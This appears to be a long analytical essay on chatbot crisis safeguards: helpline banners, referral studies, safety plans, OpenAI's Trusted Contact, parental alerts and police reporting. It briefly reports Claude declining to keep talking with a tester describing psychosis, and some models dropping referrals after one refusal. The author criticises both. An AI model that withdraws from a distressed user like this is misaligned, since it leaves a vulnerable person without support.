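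The user can dismiss the banner, and neither using nor ignoring it affects their account. Once shown, it does not reappear for about two hours, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. This spares people from constant interruptions. But in the phone surveys by Coppersmith and colleagues, the desire to die often changed within 45 minutes, so someone who dismisses the banner may be at their worst before it can appear again.

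Claude can still suggest a helpline in its replies during those two hours, but it is unclear how reliably it does so. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the user first refused it, though it kept asking whether the user was safe. Those tests used the model without the app's instructions. In *Claude*, Common Sense Media's risk assessment of the app, testers found that earlier Claude models kept directing them to real-world help even when they pushed back.

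Other companies have similar designs with a few important differences:

- **OpenAI.** ChatGPT may show a small message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in". It also uses ThroughLine's directory and lets people contact local helplines through one-click messages, as OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains.
- **Google.** Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, announced a "one-touch" panel for Gemini, from which a user can call, text or chat with a helpline. Once it has appeared, the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation.
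- **Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.** Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, compared company policies in February 2026 for the non-profit Partnership on AI. Meta's policies for its Llama models left it to outside developers whether to show a banner. xAI's Grok gave crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently, and DeepSeek had no public policy on the subject.

Google's panel is better for a distressed user than a banner that disappears, because someone who isn't ready to use it at first can do so twenty minutes later without having to remember or search for anything. A panel also helps when the model's reply doesn't name a specific service. In research by Sentio, which trains therapists, only 41% of one chatbot's replies named a specific service.

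### How many people use a referral

Wysa, which makes a mental health chatbot, reported that 2.4% of users chose to call a helpline after the app confirmed they were in crisis, even though it repeatedly encouraged them to. Wysa's *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises* describes a sample of 19,950 users, of whom 1,038 had a crisis on the app within a year, so the 2.4% represents at most about 25 people. The figure may miss people who called later from another phone, and some may have preferred the safety plan or calming exercises that Wysa also offered. Even so, the true rate would have to be many times higher for calling a helpline to be the usual response.

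People who already use chatbots for support may be especially reluctant to call a helpline. Of the 53 people in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* who had turned to AI in a crisis, 52.8% had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. Most said family or friends were at least sometimes available. One respondent wrote that ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort".

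*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help to 89.1% of them, and nearly all of those people approved of the suggestion. But people who received it more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone the user trusted. They were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggestions of professional or crisis help were.

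The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show that the suggestions caused the contact. For example, a chatbot may suggest contacting friends mainly to users who have mentioned having some. The result still gives companies a reason to test a banner or reply that lets the user choose between a helpline and someone they know.

Helplines could also measure how many people chatbots send them by asking users whether a chatbot referred them. *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations* (Olson, Madeira and Zuromski, 2026) examined comments about chatbots in more than 12,000 conversations with the American service Crisis Text Line in 2025, but such conversations do not show how many people a chatbot sent.

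### Addressing the reasons for not making contact

The best evidence that software can increase the use of crisis services comes from a trial on Koko, an anonymous app where people supported one another by text. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomly divided 39,450 new users into two groups as they joined. Classifiers identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling uncertain cases. All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services.

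People in the control group then carried on using the app. The app asked those in the other group to be honest about how likely they were to try the services. Only 21.8% said "very likely". The rest saw a menu of possible reasons for not wanting to, and could tap one to read a short response. The most common reasons were:

- "I just want to chat" (53.1%);
- not wanting the police to come (42.5%);
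- thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%);
- distrust of professionals (19.7%);
- having no phone (13.7%).

Someone who feared the police, for example, read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

Five hours later, the app began asking people whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. On these figures, one extra person used a service for every 11 who received the intervention. But only 41.3% of the people in crisis answered. If none of the others used a service, the rates fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23. Service use was self-reported, and one of the three researchers had co-founded Koko.

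It is uncertain which part of the intervention worked. People who explored more of the menu were no more likely to use a service. The control group was not asked how likely they were to use one, so the question alone may have prompted some people in the intervention group to do so.

A Dutch trial helps to separate the two explanations. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) studied people who took an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the national helpline, 113. The 1,222 participants had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were likely to contact the helpline. All of them had to choose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. One group then received a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from a help-seeker and from counsellors, while the other received the website's usual general advice.

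The tailored message did not increase immediate contact. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who received it followed the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. Those who received it rated themselves slightly more likely to make contact later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale), but such predictions are unreliable.

In ordinary use, fewer than 10% of people who took the test went on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, everyone who finished had to choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and about a third across both groups chose the helpline. Counting everyone who dropped out as a refusal lowers that to about 22%. The trial's volunteers may have been more open to help than other visitors, though it excluded those who were keenest to call. An explicit choice with a direct link may therefore have increased use of the helpline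 link more than the carefully written messages did.

Neither trial used a modern chatbot, which can ask an open question and respond to the answer. One survey respondent in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* feared that going to hospital would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care. A menu of five reasons would not cover that, but a chatbot could help the user work out who might look after him. The chatbot would also have to describe accurately what a helpline does. A participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) avoided 988 after the service had checked their location, and a promise of complete privacy would make such distrust worse.

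### What helplines achieve

Anthropic and OpenAI tell users that research shows crisis counselling reduces distress. Most of that research compares the same callers at different times. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007), Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres. Counsellors assessed the callers at the beginning and end of the call, and suicidal feelings eased significantly in between. Among the 380 callers who were followed up, hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease over the following weeks.

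Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much of this improvement came from the call. People probably ring when they feel worst, and intense suicidal feelings tend to subside within hours anyway. The two thirds of callers missing from the follow-up may also have fared worse.

There is no randomised evidence that calling a helpline prevents suicide, because leaving half of all callers unanswered as a control group would be indefensible. In the closest experiment, published in 2013, Gould and colleagues randomised the order in which 17 centres trained their counsellors in suicide intervention. Across 1,507 calls, people who spoke to a trained counsellor were more likely to feel less suicidal, less depressed and more hopeful by the end. This suggests that callers improve partly because of what the counsellor does, not just because time passes.

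Written crisis services matter because many Koko users wanted to chat in writing. In the trial's treatment group, 18.5% reported using a crisis text line and 5.2% a suicide hotline. Gould and colleagues surveyed people who had used the American lifeline's online chat. Of those with suicidal thoughts, about two thirds found it helpful and just under half felt less suicidal afterwards, so users may still be in crisis after a successful transfer.

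A future trial could randomise the encouragement to contact a crisis service, as the Koko trial did, and follow people for months instead of hours. It would need very many participants to detect a change in suicide attempts, but chatbot companies are among the few organisations that could recruit them.

### Waiting times and coverage

Help pages for both Claude and ChatGPT warn that helplines can be busy and suggest trying another form of contact, but neither page states how long people wait. The US government reported in 2023 that the average wait for 988 had fallen from more than two minutes to less than one during the service's first year. Waits are longer than average at the worst hours, and even a short wait takes up a meaningful share of a crisis that develops within ten minutes.

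Coverage is a harder problem outside rich countries. Saltz and Leibowicz cite World Health Organization figures showing that about 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries. ThroughLine's 1,500 services average about nine per country, but a directory can count a country as covered when it lists a single line. That line may close at night, have too few volunteers or not offer support in the user's language. Each number also has to work. ThroughLine's *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* claims that half the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date, though the company sells verified listings and so has an interest in saying this.

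A better banner could send more people to a service that cannot answer them. Google has pledged $30 million over three years, or $10 million a year, to helplines worldwide, partly to expand their capacity. Companies should at least avoid showing a service when it is closed. Where no helpline is available, the chatbot should help the user reach a clinic, a neighbour or a relative.

### Designs that ask less of the user

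| Design | What it spares the user | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One suggested service, with others behind a link | comparing services | partly deployed: banners select by location but often list several |
| One-tap call, text or chat | finding and entering a number | deployed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| An option that stays on screen | remembering the number | deployed by Google |
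| A counsellor who joins the chat | leaving the conversation and starting contact | a proposal for general-purpose chatbots |
| A summary passed on with permission | explaining everything again | a proposal |
| A check-in some hours later | asking for help a second time | used for research on Koko; otherwise mostly a proposal |

Deployed designs make it easier to contact a crisis service, but the user still has to do it. In clinical care, the alternative is a "warm handoff", in which one professional introduces the patient directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. As of early 2026, they knew of no company that connected users at risk of self-harm directly to human support. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals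 whom people could reach through ChatGPT. ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises a conversational guide that connects people to services, but the guide is software rather than a person.

In a transfer, the counsellor would join the existing conversation, so the user would not have to open another app, dial or think of an opening line. This could suit the people on Koko who just wanted to chat, but many would dislike it. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, participants ranked six responses to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and 21.8% put an immediate connection to a person first while 24.8% put it last. Overall, they preferred the chatbot to acknowledge what they had written and then show crisis resources.

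The people at greatest risk were the least keen on being handed over. On a scale where higher scores meant a stronger preference for resources or a handoff over continued conversation, the average was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with them and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of higher risk. So people at high risk were divided rather than opposed. A transfer should start with an offer that explains who would join, what they would be able to read and when they might call emergency services.

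Staffing would be expensive but possible. About 1.35 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If a tenth of them accepted a transfer and each conversation took 45 minutes, the service would need about 3,400 counsellors, each spending 30 hours a week in conversation. Automatic transfers would require far more counsellors, because most flags are false alarms.

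Passing on a summary is simpler. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently sends anything from the conversation to a helpline, which protects privacy but forces the user to start again. The chatbot could draft a few lines saying what has happened, whether the user feels in immediate danger and what they want from the call. The user could correct the draft, then send or delete it. The Social Science Research Council notes that people in crisis may be unable to take in terms of service or a privacy policy, so the request for permission has to be specific and brief. The counsellor should treat the summary as a starting point, because a model may misreport what the user wrote.

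In the Koko trial, 41.3% of people who had been in crisis hours earlier replied to a follow-up message that was only meant to collect data. People at high risk were slightly less likely to reply, though the difference could be due to chance. A chatbot could check in at the same point to ask whether the user had reached anyone and to offer the service again.

### Staying until someone answers

The chatbot should keep talking with the user until they have reached someone. A clinician interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* said that only giving a crisis number could make people feel that the AI was "hanging up on them". The user would then be alone during the riskiest part, after disclosing suicidal thoughts and before another person has replied. The chatbot also needs to stay available in case a user who refused help changes their mind.

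Until a counsellor answers, the chatbot can also write a first text message for the user to send, such as "I'm having thoughts of suicide and don't know how to start." It can keep talking with the user while they wait in the queue, and suggest the text line if nobody picks up the phone. Once the counsellor answers, the chatbot should encourage the user to give the counsellor their full attention.

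Continuing to talk also carries a risk, because the chatbot can become a substitute for the help it is supposed to arrange. Nepal and colleagues found that models that kept recommending outside help for longer were generally less likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). A model needs to keep recommending that help and also check whether the user is safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral through nearly all ten refusals but hardly ever asked about safety.

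Common Sense Media prefers that chatbots hand users off quickly rather than talk with them at length. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and refused help, Claude said it would not keep engaging, and the assessment praised it for this. A chatbot can be right to stop discussing a delusion, but refusing to talk at all leaves a frightened person without a chatbot or a counsellor to talk to, and gives them no new reason to call a counsellor.

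Commercial limits can also cut people off. When a journalist for Crisis Now tested Claude 3.7, an older model, with a message saying that they were suicidal and needed help immediately, they received a notice that they had reached their message limit. A company can exempt conversations from such limits once its classifier detects a crisis. If the classifier is wrong, the company will only have provided a few extra replies.

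## Safeguards the user sets up in advance

A person who refuses to contact anyone during a crisis may have been willing to name a friend a month earlier. Advance arrangements use that earlier willingness. They have had promising results in hospitals, mostly where a clinician helped write a plan and phoned the patient afterwards. The main chatbot version, OpenAI's Trusted Contact, depends on people finding it and switching it on before they need it.

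### Informing or binding a later self

The strictest advance arrangements are called "Ulysses contracts". As *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* explains, a patient agrees in advance to treatment or detention that clinicians will carry out even if the patient then objects. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him.

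Psychiatry uses several kinds of advance arrangement, which differ in how far they bind the person:

- A **psychiatric advance directive** records the person's wishes for their care in a crisis. They can write and sign it alone.
- A **joint crisis plan** covers similar ground, but the person and their treatment team agree on it together.
- A **self-binding directive** is a Ulysses contract. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* notes that the person can't revoke it in the kind of crisis for which they wrote it. Dutch law has allowed such directives since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

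It is unclear whether the wishes a user states while calm should override what they want in a crisis. A calm user can think more clearly and may remember how earlier crises went. But the user in crisis has to live with the consequences and may know something new, such as that a once-supportive brother has become hostile. Calm people also misjudge what intense states are like, so their instructions may not suit the actual crisis.

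An advance directive usually takes effect when a crisis impairs the person's decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies the main worry about binding directives, which is that they are most useful early in an episode, when it is hardest to be sure that the person has lost capacity. Someone who is suicidal but not psychotic may never lose capacity.

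A chatbot company can't assess a user's decision-making capacity from text, so it should not offer anything like a Ulysses contract. An arrangement that only informs someone, such as a friend, is easier to justify because it does not detain or treat anybody. The user's earlier and current wishes are also less opposed than Ulysses's were, because most people in a suicidal crisis are ambivalent. A friend who calls at the user's earlier request may be supporting something the user still partly wants.

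### Safety plans

A safety plan is a written list, in the person's own words, of what to do as a suicidal crisis develops. It usually begins with their warning signs and things they can do alone. It then lists people or places that could distract them, people who could help, professional services, and ways to make their surroundings safer. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the standard version, which a clinician and patient write together. Because the list is in order of priority, the person can start at the top without comparing options.

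Safety plans have largely replaced the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promised not to attempt suicide. *Safety Planning* reports that there is no evidence such promises work, and that patients may hide suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician. A chatbot that asked a user to promise to stay safe would run the same risk.

In the best-known study of safety plans, Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) compared 1,186 patients who were offered a plan at five emergency departments for American veterans with 454 patients who received usual care at four others. Staff also phoned the patients with plans at least twice after they left, to check on their risk, revise the plan and encourage them to attend treatment. Over six months, 3.03% of the patients with plans and 5.29% of those given usual care showed suicidal behaviour, a difference of one person for every 44 who received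 the plan and calls. Patients with plans also had about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

This study was not randomised, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls it a randomised trial. The researchers compared hospitals that may have differed in other ways. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. An earlier trial with nearly 1,400 suicidal patients at eight hospitals has the same problem. Brown University (2017) reported that patients in that trial who received extra screening, guidance on safety planning and regular phone calls made 30% fewer suicide attempts than those who had standard care.

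*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that recruited people at high risk of suicide in two American jails and followed the 655 who were released. Everyone had a year of monitoring, with emergency referrals if needed. One group also made a safety plan in jail and later received calls from the clinician who had helped write it. This group had 42% fewer suicide events than the other, counting attempts, preparations, related hospital stays and deaths.

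The plan did not reduce the share of people who had at least one event (54.7% with a plan and 53.4% without). The difference came from people with many events, as 3.5% of those with a plan had ten or more in the year, compared with 8.6% of those without. A safety plan may therefore do more to reduce repeated attempts than to prevent the next one, at least in a group where 89% had attempted suicide before.

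The evidence for young people is weaker. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no clear effect on suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. The studies were small and had moderate to high risk of bias, so a benefit is still possible. Young people's confidence in using a plan may also matter. In research cited in *Safety Planning for Youth*, those who felt less able to take steps such as calling a hotline went on to make more suicide attempts.

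*Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a 2026 review, concludes that safety plans appear to work better with follow-up contact than alone. This limits what a chatbot company can expect from offering only a plan. Claude's crisis banner can now link to a digital safety plan made by Koko, a mental health non-profit. The plan takes about five minutes and needs no account, but no clinician helps to write it and nobody phones the user afterwards.

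The timing is also awkward, because the banner appears when a classifier has detected distress, but Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel steadier. Writing a plan while waiting for a helpline, as Anthropic also suggests, may still be a good use of the time. A chatbot could offer the plan again a day or two later, when the user is more likely to be calm enough to think about what helps.

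Claude presumably can't refer to the finished plan unless the user pastes it into the chat. If users could choose to store the plan with the chatbot, it could recognise the warning signs they had listed and show them the first step, so they would not have to remember that the plan existed. It could also store the names of people they want to contact. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* includes this feature in its criteria for rating apps, along with hotline numbers.

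### Advance directives and low uptake

Researchers have mostly tested joint crisis plans and advance directives with people who have psychosis or bipolar disorder. These illnesses can take away a person's awareness of being ill, so instructions written beforehand should be especially useful. The studies usually measure whether fewer people are hospitalized or treated against their will.

Trials of joint crisis plans have had mixed results. *CRIMSON* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2010) cites a British pilot trial in which people with a plan were less likely to undergo compulsory treatment. But *Advance decision-making in mental health* reports that two larger trials found no overall reduction. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* describes only a weak association across six trials of shared decision-making, a category that includes crisis plans.

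One possible reason is that a plan depends on other people to follow it. In the CRIMSON trial, clinicians' engagement varied. Research on joint crisis plans has found that some clinicians thought they already shared decisions with patients, while others doubted that patients' choices would be realistic. Software could at least retrieve an instruction every time. A user with bipolar disorder might write, "If I say I have a mission and haven't slept, stop discussing the mission and ask who I can call." The model would then be changing the subject at the user's own request, which might provoke less anger than a sudden refusal. No trial seems to have tested this, and models can become less reliable at following any instruction in long conversations.

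Advance arrangements help only the people who make them. In research settings, about 30–50% of eligible people complete some form of advance decision for mental health care. Uptake is higher when a trained person helps than when people receive only written information, and some evidence suggests that peer workers do about as well as clinicians. In the French trial described in *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorders*, specially trained peer workers helped people write down their wishes and invited them to name a healthcare agent and share the document with that agent and their psychiatrist. A page of app settings offers much less help than this.

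Few people may set up a safeguard in advance without help, as voluntary no-purchase lists for firearms show. Several American states, including Washington, Virginia and Utah, let people add themselves to a list that stops them from buying a gun, as protection in a later crisis. In a 2017 survey led by Fredrick Vars, the law professor who proposed the idea, 46% of 200 psychiatric patients said they would sign up, but very few people have joined the real lists. To join, people have to hear that the list exists, imagine needing it and complete the paperwork, none of which a survey requires.

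### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began introducing Trusted Contact in May 2026 as an adult counterpart to its parental alerts. It works in six steps, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its later help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | The user enters one adult's name and email address, and preferably a phone number | The user has not heard of the feature, expects no crisis or has nobody to name |
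| Acceptance | The contact has a week to accept an invitation | The contact declines or overlooks it |
| Detection | Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | The user only hints, or writes from another account |
| Notice to the user | ChatGPT warns that it may alert the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them | The user stops writing or removes the contact |
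| Human review | Trained reviewers read the conversation, with a target of under one hour | The review takes too long, or the reviewers misjudge the danger |
| Alert | The contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app | The contact is asleep, busy or unsure what to do |

The alert tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and asks them to get in touch with the user. It links to advice on how to do so, but includes no part of the conversation. The message also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, which may make people more willing to accept the role.

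Leaving the conversation out of the alert protects the user's privacy and probably makes people more willing to enrol. But the contact can't tell whether the user made an ambiguous remark or is in immediate danger. A friend who asks "Are you all right?" may hear "Fine" and leave it there. The alert would be more useful if it opened with advice to ask directly about suicide.

OpenAI notifies users before their conversation goes to reviewers, and states that without this notice, no reviewer will see the conversation and the contact will not receive an alert. This makes the process unusually open. A user may decide to call the contact first, and someone who has changed their mind has time to prevent the alert.

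Users can remove a trusted contact in the settings. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* describes a removal button and a confirmation step, with no waiting period. It does not explain whether removing a contact stops a review that has already begun. The contact receives a brief notice of the removal, which gives no reason to worry but might prompt a perceptive friend to call.

Contacts who want to leave have to go through customer support, and OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says this may take up to a week. The user, who might be in crisis, can therefore end the arrangement much faster than the contact can. Correcting a phone number can also leave a gap, because the user has to remove the contact and send a new invitation, and the feature stays inactive until the contact accepts it. Someone who has declined an invitation cannot receive another from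 the same user, even if they later regret declining.

The one-hour target is reasonable for crises that last a few hours, but too slow when a person acts within minutes of deciding to. In such cases, an alert could arrive in time only if the user had written something worrying well before the decision. OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature alone and says it is not an emergency service.

When NPR tested Trusted Contact in September 2026, ChatGPT did not tell new users about the feature, and the feature did not cover voice conversations. OpenAI gave NPR no enrollment figures. The failure to tell new users is probably the most damaging of these gaps, because people who have never needed such a feature have little reason to look for it in the settings.

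Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher, is right that the feature leaves the responsibility with the user, but choosing a contact in advance is a much lighter responsibility than calling one during a crisis. Reluctance to confide, which Whiteside thought needed exploring in Sophie Rottenberg's case, is a harder problem. A person who is hiding suicidal thoughts from everyone close to them may see the feature as a way their secret could get out.

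### How many people an alert could reach

The share of people in crisis who benefit from a feature like this depends on four things:

reach = enrolment × detection × review × timely response

Here detection is the share of enrolled users in crisis whom the software flags. Review is the share of those flagged users whom the reviewers correctly confirm are in crisis. Timely response is the share of alerts that lead the contact to respond in time. The percentages below are illustrative because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

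| Out of 10,000 users in crisis | With 5% enrolment | With 40% enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, with a contact who accepted | 500 | 4,000 |
| Flagged by the software (90%) | 450 | 3,600 |
| Confirmed by reviewers (95%) | about 428 | 3,420 |
| Contact responds in time (50%) | about 214 | 1,710 |
| **Reach** | **2.1%** | **17.1%** |

With 5% enrolment, perfect detection would raise reach only from 2.1% to 2.4%. Perfect detection, review and response together could not raise it above 5%. A company that wants this feature to reach more users should therefore work on enrolment first. If one in five enrolled users removed their contact during a crisis, before the alert went out, reach would fall to 1.7% in the first case and 13.7% in the second.

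The formula assumes that people who enrol are like those who do not, which is unlikely. People with a reliable friend are more likely to name one, and that friend is more likely to respond, so the response rate could be higher than 50%. But people who feel like a burden may be at higher risk and less willing to enrol, so the feature could reach a smaller share of the most dangerous crises than of all crises.

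More enrolment also adds work for reviewers. With 800 million weekly users and the classifier from the earlier worked example, which flagged about 1.1% of all users, 5% enrolment would send about 450,000 cases a week to human review. At five minutes per case, the company would need about 950 full-time reviewers. At 40% enrolment it would need about 7,600, or it would have to make the classifier stricter and miss more people. If it did neither, reviewers would soon be unable to meet the one-hour target.

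### Ways to raise enrolment

The simplest change is to ask people about these safeguards when they create an account. This would reach new users who would never look through the settings, and most of them would be calm at the time. But they would also be in a hurry to try the product, and many would not expect ever to discuss suicide with it. Asking at sign-up would also miss the hundreds of millions of people who already have an account.

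A company could instead require every user to answer yes or no when asked to name a contact. People who would have liked a contact but never got round to naming one would then have to consider it. Users should be able to say no without being pressed, because someone who names a contact only to get past the screen may choose badly. A no given in a few seconds is also weak evidence that the person would refuse again next year.

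Periodic prompts deal with that problem. Even enrolled users might benefit from an occasional question about whether the contact is still right, since friendships end and phone numbers change. The best time for a prompt may be a few days after a crisis, when the person is calmer but has a recent reason to take the offer seriously. The chatbot could also ask what makes them hesitate, as Whiteside would have wanted. Users would probably start dismissing weekly prompts.

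None of these methods is likely to reach 40% on its own. That figure is within the 30–50% range found for advance decisions in mental health research, but those participants had serious illnesses and often had a trained person to help them. ChatGPT could imitate some of that help by drafting the first message to a friend. OpenAI already suggests wording for this conversation, such as asking what kind of check-in would work for the friend. Letting people enrol through a clinician or peer worker, who could discuss the choice with them, would also help.

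If removing a contact took effect only after a 24-hour cooling-off period, the contact would still be in place through most short crises. Virginia's no-purchase list similarly keeps people on it for 21 days after they ask to leave. A delay adds a small binding commitment to an arrangement that otherwise only informs, so users should agree to it when they enrol. A company could let them choose no delay, a day or a week.

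Fear of being locked in may put some people off. But even a week's delay would bind users far less than a self-binding directive, because they could still stop writing or open another account to avoid an alert. To find out whether people want this choice, a company could offer the options to random groups of users and measure how many enroll, how many try to remove their contact shortly after a warning, and how many of those later put the contact back.

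### Coercive partners and people with no one to name

Any delay in removing a trusted contact is dangerous if the contact is an abuser. A controlling partner may insist on being named, or take the user's phone and complete the nomination. He would then learn from any alert that the user had discussed suicide, and could use this in a custody dispute to portray the user as unstable. Notifying him of his removal is also risky, because it reveals that the user has tried to escape his supervision.

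Users therefore need to be able to block a particular person immediately, without proof or explanation, even if they have chosen a cooling-off period. The delay could apply only to turning off all alerts. This would work much better with two contacts than with the one ChatGPT allows, since the other could stay in place. The company should also let users remove a contact without notifying that person. This would lose the small chance that a notice prompts a good friend to call, but an abuser's reaction to a notice could do far more harm. Asking users privately at enrolment whether anyone pressed them to sign up might catch some cases of coercion, though not if the abuser was holding the phone.

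Some people have no one to name as a contact, which is probably common among those who rely heavily on a chatbot. OpenAI recommends naming a relative or close friend, which doesn't help them much. A therapist or support worker might agree to take the role, but an email sent to a clinic on a weekend night may go unread until Monday.

An organisation that is always open would be a better substitute for a trusted contact. A user could agree in advance that a helpline or a trained peer supporter may contact them if the chatbot detects a crisis, and could choose a call or a text. They could also state when, if ever, the person contacting them may involve the emergency services. Helplines would need money and staff for this, and a call from a stranger will not suit everyone. But isolated users could set this up without already having someone they trust.

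## Alerting other people when the user has not asked for it

Most users in a crisis will not have named a contact in advance, and some will turn down every offer of help. The company can then leave the decision with the user or alert someone else. Alerting someone else does not depend on the user's judgment at all, but it can do more harm than other safeguards if the company has misread the conversation.

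### Four steps of increasing intrusion

| Step | Who decides | On what information | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the chat | The company, after software flags it | The flagged messages and the conversation around them | Under an hour is OpenAI's target for Trusted Contact |
| A parent receives an alert | A trained reviewer at the company | The same text, with no chance to question the user | Reportedly hours |
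| A crisis team visits | At 988, a counsellor with a supervisor on call | A live conversation | The decision comes during the call, and travel time varies |
| Emergency services visit | At 988, a counsellor, ideally with a supervisor's approval | A live conversation, plus any location that 911 can find | The decision comes during the call |

Having a person read the conversation is already an intrusion, because the user was writing to software. Adults who have set up Trusted Contact get a warning before anyone reads their conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) mentions no such warning for teenagers.

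A mobile crisis team is a group of mental health workers who travel to the person in crisis, often instead of the police. OpenAI's April 2026 policy mentions parents, trusted contacts and the police, but not crisis teams, so it has no option between messaging someone the user knows and reporting the user to the police.

A crisis counsellor can also find out more than a company's reviewer can, because the counsellor can ask whether the caller is alone or has already done something to harm themselves. The reviewer has only a transcript, and the user may have closed the app an hour before the reviewer reads it.

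### Parental alerts and age prediction

ChatGPT can alert a parent about a teenager only if their accounts are linked. Either one can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. If the software then detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small, specially trained team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The parent cannot read the conversation. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false because it considers that better than not alerting parents at all.

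When the feature launched, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts would probably reach parents hours after the worrying conversation. That is too slow for many crises, but an alert may still help a teenager whose suicidal thoughts come back the next evening, because the parent will know by then.

A teenager can unlink the account, but the parent then receives a notice. The notice makes it harder for the teenager to leave secretly, but it also makes the arrangement more coercive.

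Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The software bases its estimate on signals such as behaviour. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software now keeps checking new signals and can reassign a user later. Adults wrongly placed in the teen version can prove their age through Persona, an outside company. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not published how often the software misjudges people.

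Age prediction can trigger stricter replies for a 15-year-old, but it doesn't provide a parent's phone number. The system can alert a parent only if the teenager has already linked an account, so these alerts, like Trusted Contact, don't help users who haven't enrolled.

It is unclear what happens when no parent responds. *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* quotes OpenAI as promising that it would try to reach a minor's parents first and, if it could not, "will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm". When it launched parental controls, however, OpenAI wrote that it was still working out when and how to contact the authorities. Its April 2026 policy mentions only the message to parents.

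The alerts may also fail to arrive. Common Sense Media's October 2026 tests produced only two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The number of missed alerts may be lower than 448, because some prompts may not have called for an alert and one alert can cover several messages. OpenAI disputes the findings.

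### What OpenAI reports to the police

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. OpenAI might refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people.

| Situation | August 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult at risk of self-harm | No police referral | No announced change on police referral; a contact whom the user named may receive an alert |
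| Teenager at risk of self-harm | No parental alerts yet | Alert to a linked parent after human review |
| User who may harm others | OpenAI "may" tell the police | OpenAI notifies the police if the risk is imminent and credible |
| Teenager whose account OpenAI closes over violence | No parental alerts yet | Alert to a linked parent, since July 2026 |

OpenAI's policy on violence has changed more than its policy on suicide. The company now notifies the police even if a user has not specified a target, method and time, as long as the risk appears imminent and credible. On self-harm, the April 2026 policy neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier statement, and it leaves any call to the emergency services to the user.

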